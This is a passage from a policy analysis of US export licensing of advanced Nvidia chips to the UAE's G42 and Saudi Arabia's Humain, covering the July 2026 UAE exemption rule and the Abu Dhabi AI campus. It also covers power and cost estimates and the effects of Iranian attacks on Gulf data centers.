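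More is known about G42's arrangements than Humain's. G42 said the Regulated Technology Environment would govern its chips. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a shared monitoring system. He said it could give US officials "total transparency" about whether anyone was misusing the company's clusters, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). The system would be a strong safeguard if it works as he said, but he described only an agreement to build it.

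The published conditions do not mention investment in the United States, but the Saudi and UAE governments treated chips and investment as parts of one relationship. Bin Salman had told Trump the day before that Saudi Arabia would raise its planned US investments from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the UAE's ambassador welcomed the licences and then listed what his country was funding in America, including data centers, energy systems and chip plants. He went further in May 2026, in *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, and said that a significant part of the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment commitment was about accelerating technology cooperation. There is no public evidence, however, that BIS could revoke a licence over a missed investment.

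### What 35,000 chips amount to

Humain's October 2026 plan implies about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, which gives the power each company's licensed chips would need:

35,000 GPUs × 3.1 kilowatts ≈ 110 MW

The table compares this with the announced projects.

| Project | Announced size | Share that 110 MW would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW | 55% |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1,000 MW | 11% |
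| Abu Dhabi campus, complete | 5,000 MW | 2% |
| Humain's data center for xAI | 500 MW | 22% |
| Humain's target for 2030 | 1,900 MW | 6% |

On the morning of the authorization, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, Hancock reported. The licence covered 6% of them. At 3.1 kilowatts each, the 600,000 chips would need about 1,860 MW, almost exactly Humain's 2030 target. Fortune reported that one agreement announced during the same visit, with Nvidia and Amazon, called for 150,000 chips in Riyadh. That is more than four times the number the Commerce Department had licensed Humain to buy.

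The 110 MW figure may be too high. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* reports that the market research firm TrendForce estimated that a 72-chip GB300 server uses about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need only 68 MW before cooling and would use even less of each project's capacity. The number of GPUs could also be higher, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two GPUs. If the Commerce Department was counting modules, each company could have 70,000 GPUs drawing up to 220 MW, still less than a quarter of Stargate UAE's capacity.

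### How many of the chips had arrived by late 2026

Both companies have received chips under the new policy, but neither they nor the US government has published a total. Humain was the first to receive them. Amin announced a shipment of Nvidia's latest GPUs on 29 December 2025, less than six weeks after the authorization, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025), but did not say how many. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 Humain was also running AMD's MI355X chips for customers. These may or may not count toward the 35,000.

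The UAE waited longer. On 8 May 2026 Al Otaiba said that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived and that more were on the way, but he again gave no number. Epoch AI still listed Stargate UAE's operating capacity as zero in November 2026. This is only weak evidence that the building was empty, because Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old and it expected the first 200 MW to start in December.

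Anywhere from a small fraction to all of the authorized chips could therefore have arrived by late 2026. The limit has also become less important for G42, because a US rule in July 2026 let approved UAE companies import chips without individual licences, which Humain still needs.

### The case for permissive licensing

Mohammed Soliman makes the fullest case for the licences in the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). He sees the competition with China as a "compute marathon" that the country with more computing power will win, and argues that the United States can expand faster by building with partners abroad. US cloud companies would get secure sites from which to serve Asia and Africa, and the Gulf would keep using American technology as it grew. He saw the 35,000 chips mostly as a precedent for much larger sales, and so far he has been right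 about that. iFynx's *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026) reports that Qatar signed its own AI agreement with Washington in November 2026, with a ceiling of 300,000 chips through 2028.

His argument about total computing power depends on whether electricity or chips are scarce. If US data centers are short of electricity, chips that would otherwise sit in a warehouse can run in Abu Dhabi. If Nvidia cannot make enough chips, every rack sent to the Gulf means one fewer for US data centers. Both shortages exist, so some of the Gulf's computing power is probably additional and some is only relocated.

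Revenue is a weaker reason, at least for now. Humain's Saudi loan implies a price of roughly $36,000 per GPU. At that price, the two authorizations together are worth about $2.5 billion, or 2% of Nvidia's data center revenue in its latest quarter. Humain's 600,000 chips would bring in over $21 billion, which is a large order but still a small part of Nvidia's business when spread over several years.

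Supporters also say that selling chips gives Washington leverage. This is partly true because data centers need new chips every few years, and a government that depends on American chips has a reason to keep its promises. But the best example, G42's break with China, came when chips were hard to get. The United States had leverage because it could plausibly refuse to approve sales, and it loses some of that leverage with every approval it would be embarrassed to reverse.

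It is also unclear how likely the Gulf was to turn to China. ServerNews notes that Huawei tried to sell AI chips to the UAE. But Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. That was easy to say once the American chips had arrived, and he might have spoken differently if the US had refused to license them.

Soliman wants US chip licences to include safeguards. He asks the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements and set a standard delivery timeline, because chips lose much of their value while a buyer waits for permission. Publishing the requirements would also help critics, who currently cannot check whether the conditions are strict.

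### The case against it

Within days of the May 2025 agreements, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, objected that nobody had explained how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep the chips from China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, thought the danger was exaggerated because the racks weigh about two tons each and an inspector can count them on site.

Sacks has a good point about theft, since a rack G42 has installed in Abu Dhabi is much harder to lose than a box of loose chips, and G42 would risk its whole supply by helping a smuggler. But G42 and Humain both rent out computing power, and an inspector who counts every rack will not learn who is using them over the network. Officials need customer records and usage data to find that out. The shared monitoring system that Helberg described is meant to provide them for G42, which makes it more important than any inspection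 of the building.

Critics also worry about offshoring computing power that the United States might one day need for its own security. Biden's BIS, under Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, addressed this concern in the AI Diffusion Rule by limiting where US cloud companies could build. A data center abroad is subject to another government's decisions and may be within range of another country's weapons. Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in 2026, according to ServerNews. Al Otaiba has since promised to "harden what needs hardening".

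The November 2025 licences, at 110 MW per company, moved very little computing power out of the United States. The objection applies much more to the gigawatts that the Gulf states want next, which Raimondo's BIS had proposed to deal with before anyone built them. The Trump administration instead approved a small first quantity and left the larger ones for later negotiation. Officials can therefore see how G42 and Humain behave before approving more, provided they collect the evidence and are willing to refuse if it is bad.

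## The July 2026 rule exempting approved UAE buyers from licences

On 10 July 2026, only two months after the UAE announced its first delivery of chips, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let G42 import as many as it wanted without a licence. The same rule exempted the UAE government and eight US companies operating in the country. So when Huang resigned four months later, nervous officials could not hold up G42's imports by delaying a new licence.

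### How the rule works

Before the rule, BIS listed the UAE in Country Group B, which qualifies a country for some routine exemptions, but also in Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missile technology. The D listings cancelled many of Group B's benefits. A US company needed a licence even to send certain drones to a UAE trade show for display, according to the rule's text (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). BIS removed the UAE from both D groups and added it to Group A:5, alongside India, South Korea and European allies.

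That change alone would have let every ordinary buyer in the UAE receive AI chips without a licence, because BIS was enforcing its licence requirement only for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6. BIS did not want to exempt all of these buyers, so it kept the requirement for the UAE specifically and exempted a list of approved buyers.

For less powerful AI chips, it did this by adding the UAE by name to the existing requirement. For the most powerful ones, including the GB300, it relied on a worldwide licence requirement left over from Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains. BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, so the exemption's current effect depends partly on what the November rule replaced it with.

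The July rule covers much more than chips. Approved buyers can receive some military items, commercial satellites, and equipment for oil production, desalination and nuclear power under Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a standing permission that replaces individual licences if the exporter meets its conditions. BIS also lifted restrictions on American support for the UAE's drone programs. But Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) cautions that every item stays on the control list and that an exporter without a valid exemption still needs a licence.

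### The approved buyers

The list is short, and its members do not all have the same rights.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other goods under STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
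| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | Not applicable |
| All other companies | No | No | Not applicable |

The government's approval does not cover state-owned corporations or contractors, so the national oil company would have to apply like any private business. The US companies' approval covers all their subsidiaries, but G42's entry lists only one, G42 Cloud Technology. Core42, which runs much of the group's cloud business, has a separate entry.

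A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to tell the applicant. BIS says it will weigh US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance record. It has not said what evidence an applicant must submit, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process "undefined".

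The Departments of Defense and Energy can object to an ordinary licence application but have no stated role in these decisions. Yet adding a company to the list is a much bigger step than approving one licence, because it covers every later shipment.

Companies can also lose their approval. BIS made the list by regulation and can change it the same way, without Congress. It issued the July rule without public comment, so a reversal could be just as quick. Approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically 270 days after the rule took effect. The rule's introduction says they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply to stay on the list, but it does not define a US company. G42 might only need to register a holding company in Delaware, which would take a few days, or it might have to sell most of its shares to Americans, which would be a much bigger change.

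G42 seems to be considering both kinds of change. In September 2026, TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* relayed a Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to US companies, and that a new US-based vehicle was another option. G42 would not comment on confidential discussions. If its approval lapses, G42 would need licences again, which would be a serious setback but not a ban. The eight US companies could still import chips for their own use in Abu Dhabi.

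### A shipment of GB300 servers to G42

If a US manufacturer sold 100 racks of GB300s to G42, with 72 GPUs in each rack, the 7,200 GPUs would draw about 14 MW, excluding cooling, and cost roughly $260 million at the price implied by Humain's Saudi loan.

In June 2026, the manufacturer needed a licence because the UAE was in Group D:4. It could ship under the authorization that G42 received in November 2025, but the order would use about a fifth of the 35,000 chips allowed. G42 also had to meet the authorization's security and reporting conditions. To ship more than the limit, the manufacturer had to apply again and wait for several departments to review the application.

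From 10 July, the manufacturer instead checks the list to confirm that BIS has approved both the company finally receiving the racks and every end user in the UAE to receive chips. G42 is on the list, so if it is the only end user, the manufacturer can ship without filing an application or counting the chips against a limit. There is also no licence to which BIS could attach security conditions. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advised exporters to check whether they could also restructure existing licensed shipments and pending applications under the new exemptions.

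The manufacturer still needs a licence if a party to the deal has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or if it has reason to know that someone will use the chips to train AI models for a Chinese company whose work supports weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. According to a memo by the law firm Skadden, republished by Conventus Law (2026), it must also screen the parties against US restricted lists and sanctions and keep records. The exemption does not carry over to a new owner. If G42 later passes ten of the racks to an unlisted company in Dubai, that transfer needs its own licence.

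Under the rule, the US government no longer reviews sales to approved buyers before the hardware ships. BIS can still investigate afterwards, and it has an export control officer stationed in the UAE, but the exporter alone makes the first judgement about a sale. In July the risk may have seemed modest with a customer as prominent as G42. It has looked larger since investigators began publicly asking whether Nvidia missed or ignored warning signs about Megaspeed.

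BIS expects the rule to spare exporters only about 50 licence applications a year, saving $950 in paperwork. These numbers are a poor measure of the rule's importance, because one application can cover thousands of chips. TNW reports that the 2025 US-UAE partnership allowed for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year. At 3.1 kilowatts each, they would need about 1.6 GW, more than all of Stargate UAE.

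### The official reasons

BIS justified the upgrade mainly by citing the military relationship. The rule cites decades of cooperation against Iran and the groups it supports, including Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. It adds that the UAE "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026. In September 2024 the United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a status only India then shared. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Jerusalem Post, Emirati officials approached the White House directly after the campaign began and pointed to the trade benefits India had gained from its designation.

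These reasons explain the easier rules for drones and military equipment better than they explain the exemption for chips. An ally that helps in a war against Iran may well need spare parts quickly, but it does not follow that a commercial cloud company should have unlimited GPUs. The rule's second set of reasons, trade and investment, fits the chips better. BIS calls the UAE the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and values its direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. (That would put it ahead of Japan, usually counted as the largest direct investor, so the figure presumably includes shares and bonds.)

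BIS also needed to show that the UAE would protect what it received. It describes the country as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and says it works closely with Emirati authorities against smuggling networks. It does not identify any recent change in Emirati conduct that made the old restrictions unnecessary. In a letter of 19 August, Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, both Democrats, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to identify such a change (Office of Representative Kamlager-Dove, 2026). Their question is a good one, although the letter overstates the UAE's former status by connecting it with arms embargoes, for which BIS has a separate group, D:5.

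### What the United States got in return

The most developed criticism of the rule comes from Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, published by the law and policy site Just Security. They argue that control over computing power may prove one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, and that the administration gave it away for no new security commitments and no visible concessions on the UAE's relations with China or Russia.

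They also think the exemption takes away more than the US government's right to refuse shipments. The earlier licences carried security conditions, including limits on remote access from China, and those conditions do not apply to shipments that need no licence. They expect the US government to have less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which could make it harder to protect the weights of advanced models (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need in order to copy a model) from cyber theft.

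The official justification for the July rule is investment by the UAE. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the UAE "reaffirmed" its commitments under the May 2025 framework, including matching investments in US AI data centers. The reaffirmation has some value if Washington doubted that the money would come. But it is hard to count the investment as a concession made in return for the rule, because the UAE had already promised it and had received a chip licence under the same partnership in November 2025.

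The US would get a better return if G42 changed ownership. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company owned mostly by US investors. Leber and colleagues accept that this would give Washington more oversight. But the change had not happened when the rule took effect, and the rule's only way to enforce it is the expiry date on G42's approval. That date weakens the claim that the administration gave up control of computing power. G42 got nine months of licence-free access, and the administration can still refuse to renew it in April 2027, though refusing would be awkward. The approvals for the Emirati government and the US companies have no such deadline.

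Emirati representatives deny that the rule weakens security. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, argued that the upgrade would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate". The UAE's best evidence is the monitoring system that G42 is piloting. The UAE Embassy says in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* that the system cryptographically tracks every workload on a cluster and runs continuous automated checks that only authorized organizations are using the chips.

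US officials could learn more from a system like that than from a yearly report to BIS. But when Helberg praised it to Congress in February, he called it a model for tracking "on a voluntary basis", according to Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. The July rule does not require such monitoring, whereas a licence can make it a legal obligation. G42 has strong reason to keep the system running until April, but will have less reason if it then gets a permanent exemption.

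Senator Elizabeth Warren also questioned how the administration reached its decision. Her 5 August letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited a Politico report that the administration had overruled Commerce Department staff who warned that the technology could reach China. She added that the UAE was the only country in Group A:5 that belonged to none of the four international groups through which governments coordinate export controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) makes the same observation without expressing alarm. The firm thinks BIS vets each company on the list of approved buyers because it cannot rely on the UAE's membership in those groups.

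Democrats also suspect a conflict of interest. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser, bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, World Liberty Financial, shortly before the president's inauguration in January 2025. When Democrats raised the investment in February over the earlier chip approvals, Helberg rejected any connection, arguing that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. No investigation has found improper conduct. Even without the investment, the administration's general enthusiasm for chip exports could explain the rule, though not why it favored the UAE over its neighbors, which the war might explain.

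### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the other Gulf states

The July rule changed only the UAE's status. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE was the first Arab country to enter Group A:5, and no other Gulf state is publicly known to have received the same treatment by early December 2026. Humain still needs individual licences. Qatar's November 2026 agreement caps its chip imports, whereas the July rule sets no cap for approved buyers in the UAE.

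Lawyers disagree about how likely other countries are to get a similar exemption. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington considers comparable treatment for other Gulf partners. Squire Patton Boggs notes that BIS did not say in the rule whether it intends to use the model elsewhere. Leber and colleagues have no doubt that Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel will ask for the same treatment. Such requests became harder to make after November, when the officials who would have to approve them came under investigation for being too close to Nvidia.

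The rule gives Abu Dhabi an advantage over Riyadh with US customers as well as with suppliers. Amazon can send GB300 racks to its UAE subsidiary without a BIS licence, but it needs one to send them to Saudi Arabia. A US cloud company choosing between the two countries in late 2026 therefore had to allow for a licensing delay only in Saudi Arabia.

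## Abu Dhabi's 5-gigawatt AI campus

President Trump and UAE President Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. At 5 GW, it would be the largest group of AI data centers outside the United States. When Huang resigned 18 months later, G42 was still building the first 200 MW, or 4% of the total, and the war with Iran had reopened the question of where to build most of the rest.

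### Owners, builders and tenants

G42 is building the campus and will operate it with several US companies. The computing power is for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) and other approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The announcement promotes the location because nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles. This is a modest advantage for AI because a chatbot takes seconds to write an answer, and sending a request from Mumbai to Frankfurt instead of Abu Dhabi adds only about a tenth of a second. Electricity and fast construction are better reasons to build there.

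Stargate UAE, the 1 GW cluster, is the only part of the campus with named partners. *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), published on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, describes their roles. G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies GB300 systems, and Cisco provides network connections and security. The article also lists SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, as a partner but doesn't state its role. SoftBank is OpenAI and Oracle's partner in Stargate, the US data center venture the cluster is named after.

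Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, is doing the construction, and G42 is paying for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. The partners' announcement leaves out who pays for the chips, which cost more than the buildings. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns them and OpenAI uses them. Who owns the chips affects how much US export policy could hurt the project, because G42's exemption from chip licences has an end date, unlike Oracle's and OpenAI's.

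The UAE expects to use some of the computing capacity itself. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised that the country would be the first to enable ChatGPT nationwide, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said every Emirati government agency would be able to connect its data to leading AI models. The partners have not said how they will divide the capacity between these users and OpenAI's customers elsewhere.

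### What had been built by late 2026

G42 is building Stargate UAE in five phases and said in October 2025 that the whole cluster would take three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). That December, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund that invests in G42, said that more than 5,000 workers were on site. Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported that he expected the first 200 MW in that quarter. By June 2026 the date had become "before the end of this year" (TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026)). The new date was a few months later at most and still within the target the partners had announced at the launch.

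The first phase was still not open when the Nvidia crisis began. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) said it was expected in 2026, and on 23 November Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction. Epoch AI's forecast of a December opening is based mainly on a comparison with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate. In satellite pictures from November 2025, the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman data center but were going up faster. The comparison is weak evidence because the Ajman project is more than a year late and the war started after the pictures were taken.

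Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in January 2028, about nine months before G42's date of late 2028. Its estimate assumes that work on eight more 100 MW buildings began in stages from about December 2025, but its latest image, from November 2025, shows no clear sign of them. G42's date therefore seems safer, though the war may have made even that optimistic.

The table applies the ratio of 3.1 kilowatts per GPU from Humain's October 2026 plan to each part of the campus.

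| Part of the campus | Power | GPUs needed | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW | about 65,000 | Under construction and due by the end of 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, other four phases | 800 MW | about 260,000 | Announced, with completion expected in late 2028 |
| Rest of the campus | 4,000 MW | about 1.3 million | Announced, with locations under review and no completion date |
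| Whole campus | 5,000 MW | about 1.6 million | |

Stargate UAE would therefore hold about 320,000 GPUs in total. The first phase could hold more than the table suggests. The New Arab reported in May 2025 that it would probably have 100,000 Nvidia chips, which allows 2 kilowatts for each. Epoch AI estimates the first phase at the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, or about 100,000 GB300s, since a GB300 performs roughly 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100.

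Known deliveries are far smaller. Al Mubarak said in December 2025 that the UAE had a "couple of thousand" chips, apparently meaning advanced ones. More had arrived by May 2026, but all 35,000 GB300s allowed under G42's November 2025 licence would fill only about half of the first phase. G42 therefore needed the July exemption, or another licence, to finish the buildings it was already putting up.

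Filling the campus would take years even with US permission. The 2025 partnership reportedly allowed for up to 500,000 chips a year, so delivering the 1.6 million needed would take more than three years even if every chip went to the campus. Other Emirati buyers also want some of these chips. Aleria, another Abu Dhabi company, is deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026), although some may go to a US data center included in its expansion.

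### How trouble at Nvidia could reach the campus

The first phase was the best protected from Huang's resignation. Suppliers have to assemble racks months before a data center opens, so eleven days under an interim chief executive were too short to delay the equipment needed for December. Nvidia was also unlikely to break a contract with a prominent customer while it was trying to reassure its other customers. However, the contracts are not public. Even a strong one would not help G42 if the US government blocked a shipment, because a contract cannot force a seller to break export law.

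Later orders are more exposed to a change in Nvidia's leadership. The other four phases need about 260,000 GPUs, and neither G42 nor Nvidia has announced an order of that size. Most of these GPUs would probably be from the Vera Rubin generation or later, and a chief executive less interested in the Gulf could have given Abu Dhabi lower priority for them without cancelling anything. Huang's return removed most of that risk. The tighter compliance checks that Nvidia's board introduced in his absence remain and could slow each order slightly.

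G42 also relies on Nvidia's engineers, particularly in the months after a cluster is switched on. Parts fail often at this scale. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same failure rate, a job using 65,000 GPUs would stop about 30 times a day. Nvidia's help in finding faults and tuning the network could greatly affect how much useful work the first phase does in early 2027.

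A change of chief executive would hardly affect that help, but an export violation could end it. US rules forbid companies from servicing chips and other equipment they know were exported illegally. Nobody has publicly accused G42 of receiving such equipment. The rule matters more for Megaspeed's customers, but it means a compliance failure can disable chips that have already arrived.

The crisis could do the most harm to the campus through US export policy, and the effect would grow with each phase. G42 could bring in most of the first phase's chips before its exemption expires on 6 April 2027, but most chips for the next 800 MW would come later. If G42 buys those chips and the administration does not renew the exemption, each large order will need a licence from officials whom Congress is investigating for leniency towards Nvidia. The partners could reduce this risk by having Oracle or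 OpenAI buy the chips, because the April deadline would not apply to them. G42 would then earn rent on its buildings instead of selling computing power.

The chip supply for the remaining 4 GW will probably depend on a different US administration, because G42 expects to finish Stargate UAE only in late 2028 and Trump's term ends in January 2029. No decision in 2026 could guarantee chips for most of the campus.

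### Chips from other companies

G42 was looking beyond Nvidia a year before the crisis. In October 2025 it was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD and the chipmaker Cerebras, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

Cerebras is the supplier G42 knows best. It makes processors the size of a dinner plate by using a whole silicon wafer for each one, and G42 has been both an investor and its largest customer. In the prospectus for its planned 2024 share sale, Cerebras said that G42 had committed to buy $1.43 billion of its systems and services. The first Cerebras supercomputer for G42 had 64 systems and reportedly cost about $100 million, or $1.6 million each, and a system draws up to 23 kilowatts:

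$1.43 billion ÷ $1.6 million ≈ 900 systems

900 systems × 23 kilowatts ≈ 21 MW

That commitment was large for Cerebras at the time, but it would equip only a tenth of the first phase. Cerebras has since grown a great deal, and in January 2026 it agreed to provide OpenAI with 750 MW of computing, three-quarters the size of Stargate UAE. But OpenAI can choose where to put that capacity, and Abu Dhabi is only one possible location.

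AMD could equip much more of the campus. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy 6 GW of AMD's chips over several years, nominally more than the capacity of the whole campus. OpenAI will be an operator of Stargate UAE and is already adapting its software to AMD's chips, so it could install AMD racks in the later phases more easily than most tenants. Installing them in the first phase would be far harder because the partners chose Nvidia's GB300 systems and designed the power and cooling around racks of that kind.

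If Google or Amazon rented space in the remaining 4 GW, either could fill it with its own chips and buy nothing from Nvidia. Alternative suppliers could not equip any of the first phase, but in principle they could equip some of the next 800 MW and all of the remaining 4 GW, for which no one has announced a choice of chip. However, AMD and Google have many other customers, depend on the same Taiwanese factories as Nvidia and fall under the same US export controls.

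### The war with Iran

The war with Iran has already changed plans for the campus and came much closer to stopping work than anything that happened at Nvidia. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain again, according to Leber and colleagues.

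Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE by name in April and released a video with a map of what they said was its location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran attacked during the war. The location may have seemed convenient in 2025, when a nearby American base seemed to offer protection.

Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the campus. Four of them said that it would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of one site. The first phase would continue where it is, with some protection against attack from the air. For the rest, officials were considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, drone and missile interceptors, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. (The UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast,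 closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is.)

Both G42 and Nvidia played down the changes. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, but added that the project's details were under continuous review. In October Nvidia's Ruth Berry said that AI plans in the Middle East "have not changed" (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). The companies' statements and the sources' accounts can both be true if the companies mean the amount of computing and the sources mean its location. But Nvidia and G42 have obvious reasons to sound confident, and six sources agreeing on the outline of a redesign is fairly good evidence for it, although Reuters could not establish how close it was to a final plan.

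Splitting the campus across several sites would reduce the damage from a single attack, though it would be somewhat less efficient. Few customers need more than a gigawatt in one place, so several large sites would suit most of them. But each site would need its own substations, backup power and air defenses. US officials would also have more places to inspect, so the computerized monitoring that G42 has promised would matter more.

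The war has also weakened the UAE's advantage in construction speed. Leber and colleagues estimate that connecting a 100 MW data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the war and about two years in the United States. They assume a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year. Under those assumptions, which they call relatively conservative, a data center in the UAE earns less than one in the United States.

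The six-month delay is the assumption most open to question. Stargate UAE's first phase has slipped by about three months so far, and a three-month delay would leave the UAE roughly level with the United States on speed. Work continued through the worst of the fighting after G42 and its partners took steps to protect workers, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). But the first phase was well advanced when the war began, and later phases will need new workers, insurance and shipments through Gulf ports.

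The insurance alone would use up much of the benefit of cheap electricity. Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion:

$30 billion × 0.5% = $150 million a year

$150 million ÷ 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours ≈ 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour

A customer that would save two cents per kilowatt-hour by moving to Abu Dhabi would therefore lose most of the saving to insurance. This matters less to OpenAI, which is already committed, than to a cloud company that has seen Amazon's servers stay offline for months and is deciding whether to rent part of the other 4 GW.

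### Power, money and tenants

Electricity is not an immediate obstacle for Stargate UAE, but it could become one for the full campus. The official plan is to use nuclear, solar and gas power. Aigazine, an AI news site, cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis that four on-site gas turbines will supply about 1 GW. Their combined peak is about 1.3 GW, but gas turbines produce less power in desert heat, when the data center needs the most cooling. If the cluster relied on these turbines alone, shutting one down for repairs would remove about a quarter of its power.

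*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the campus at full size could use electricity equal to a quarter of current UAE demand. That is nearly all the output of Barakah, the country's only nuclear plant, which took more than a decade to build and already supplies homes and factories. The UAE has the gas, land and money to add this much capacity, but building it could take longer than obtaining the chips.

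Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 MW will cost $7.6 billion and the full gigawatt $37.9 billion, somewhat above Reuters' figure. If the rest of the campus costs about the same per gigawatt, all 5 GW would cost $150 billion to $190 billion. Abu Dhabi's state funds manage well over $1 trillion, so they could pay for it over several years. But the UAE has also promised to finance equally large data centers in the United States, which could double the cost while the country is paying for missile defense.

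A more basic uncertainty is who will use the other 4 GW. Maccioni reported for Reuters that G42 was still discussing the rest of the project in October 2025. Varghese reported in *New update on Stargate UAE* that a G42 update from the same period gave no completion date for the full campus. Leber and colleagues noted in 2026 that most new Gulf deals applied existing AI to industries such as banking, which takes much less computing than training new models. The UAE's AI minister described a measured expansion and rejected building "blindly" ahead of demand. If the government builds only as tenants sign up, it will waste less money, but 5 GW is then an upper limit that the campus may never reach.

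OpenAI is the main user of Stargate UAE, which gives G42 a customer but concentrates its risk. In early November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services, and regional funds were reportedly discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If Abu Dhabi's funds invest in OpenAI, their money will help the company pay for computing in G42's buildings. That makes OpenAI less likely to leave, but if demand for its services falls short, Abu Dhabi will lose money as both investor and landlord.

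## Saudi Arabia's data centers and the state company Humain

Saudi Arabia's program was at an earlier stage than Abu Dhabi's when Huang resigned. Humain had announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips and held a US licence for 35,000. Ten weeks before the resignation, its public cloud service was running on about 500 chips. Most of the plans still lacked a US licence, a final contract or a building, and some lacked all three.

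### Owners, purpose and targets

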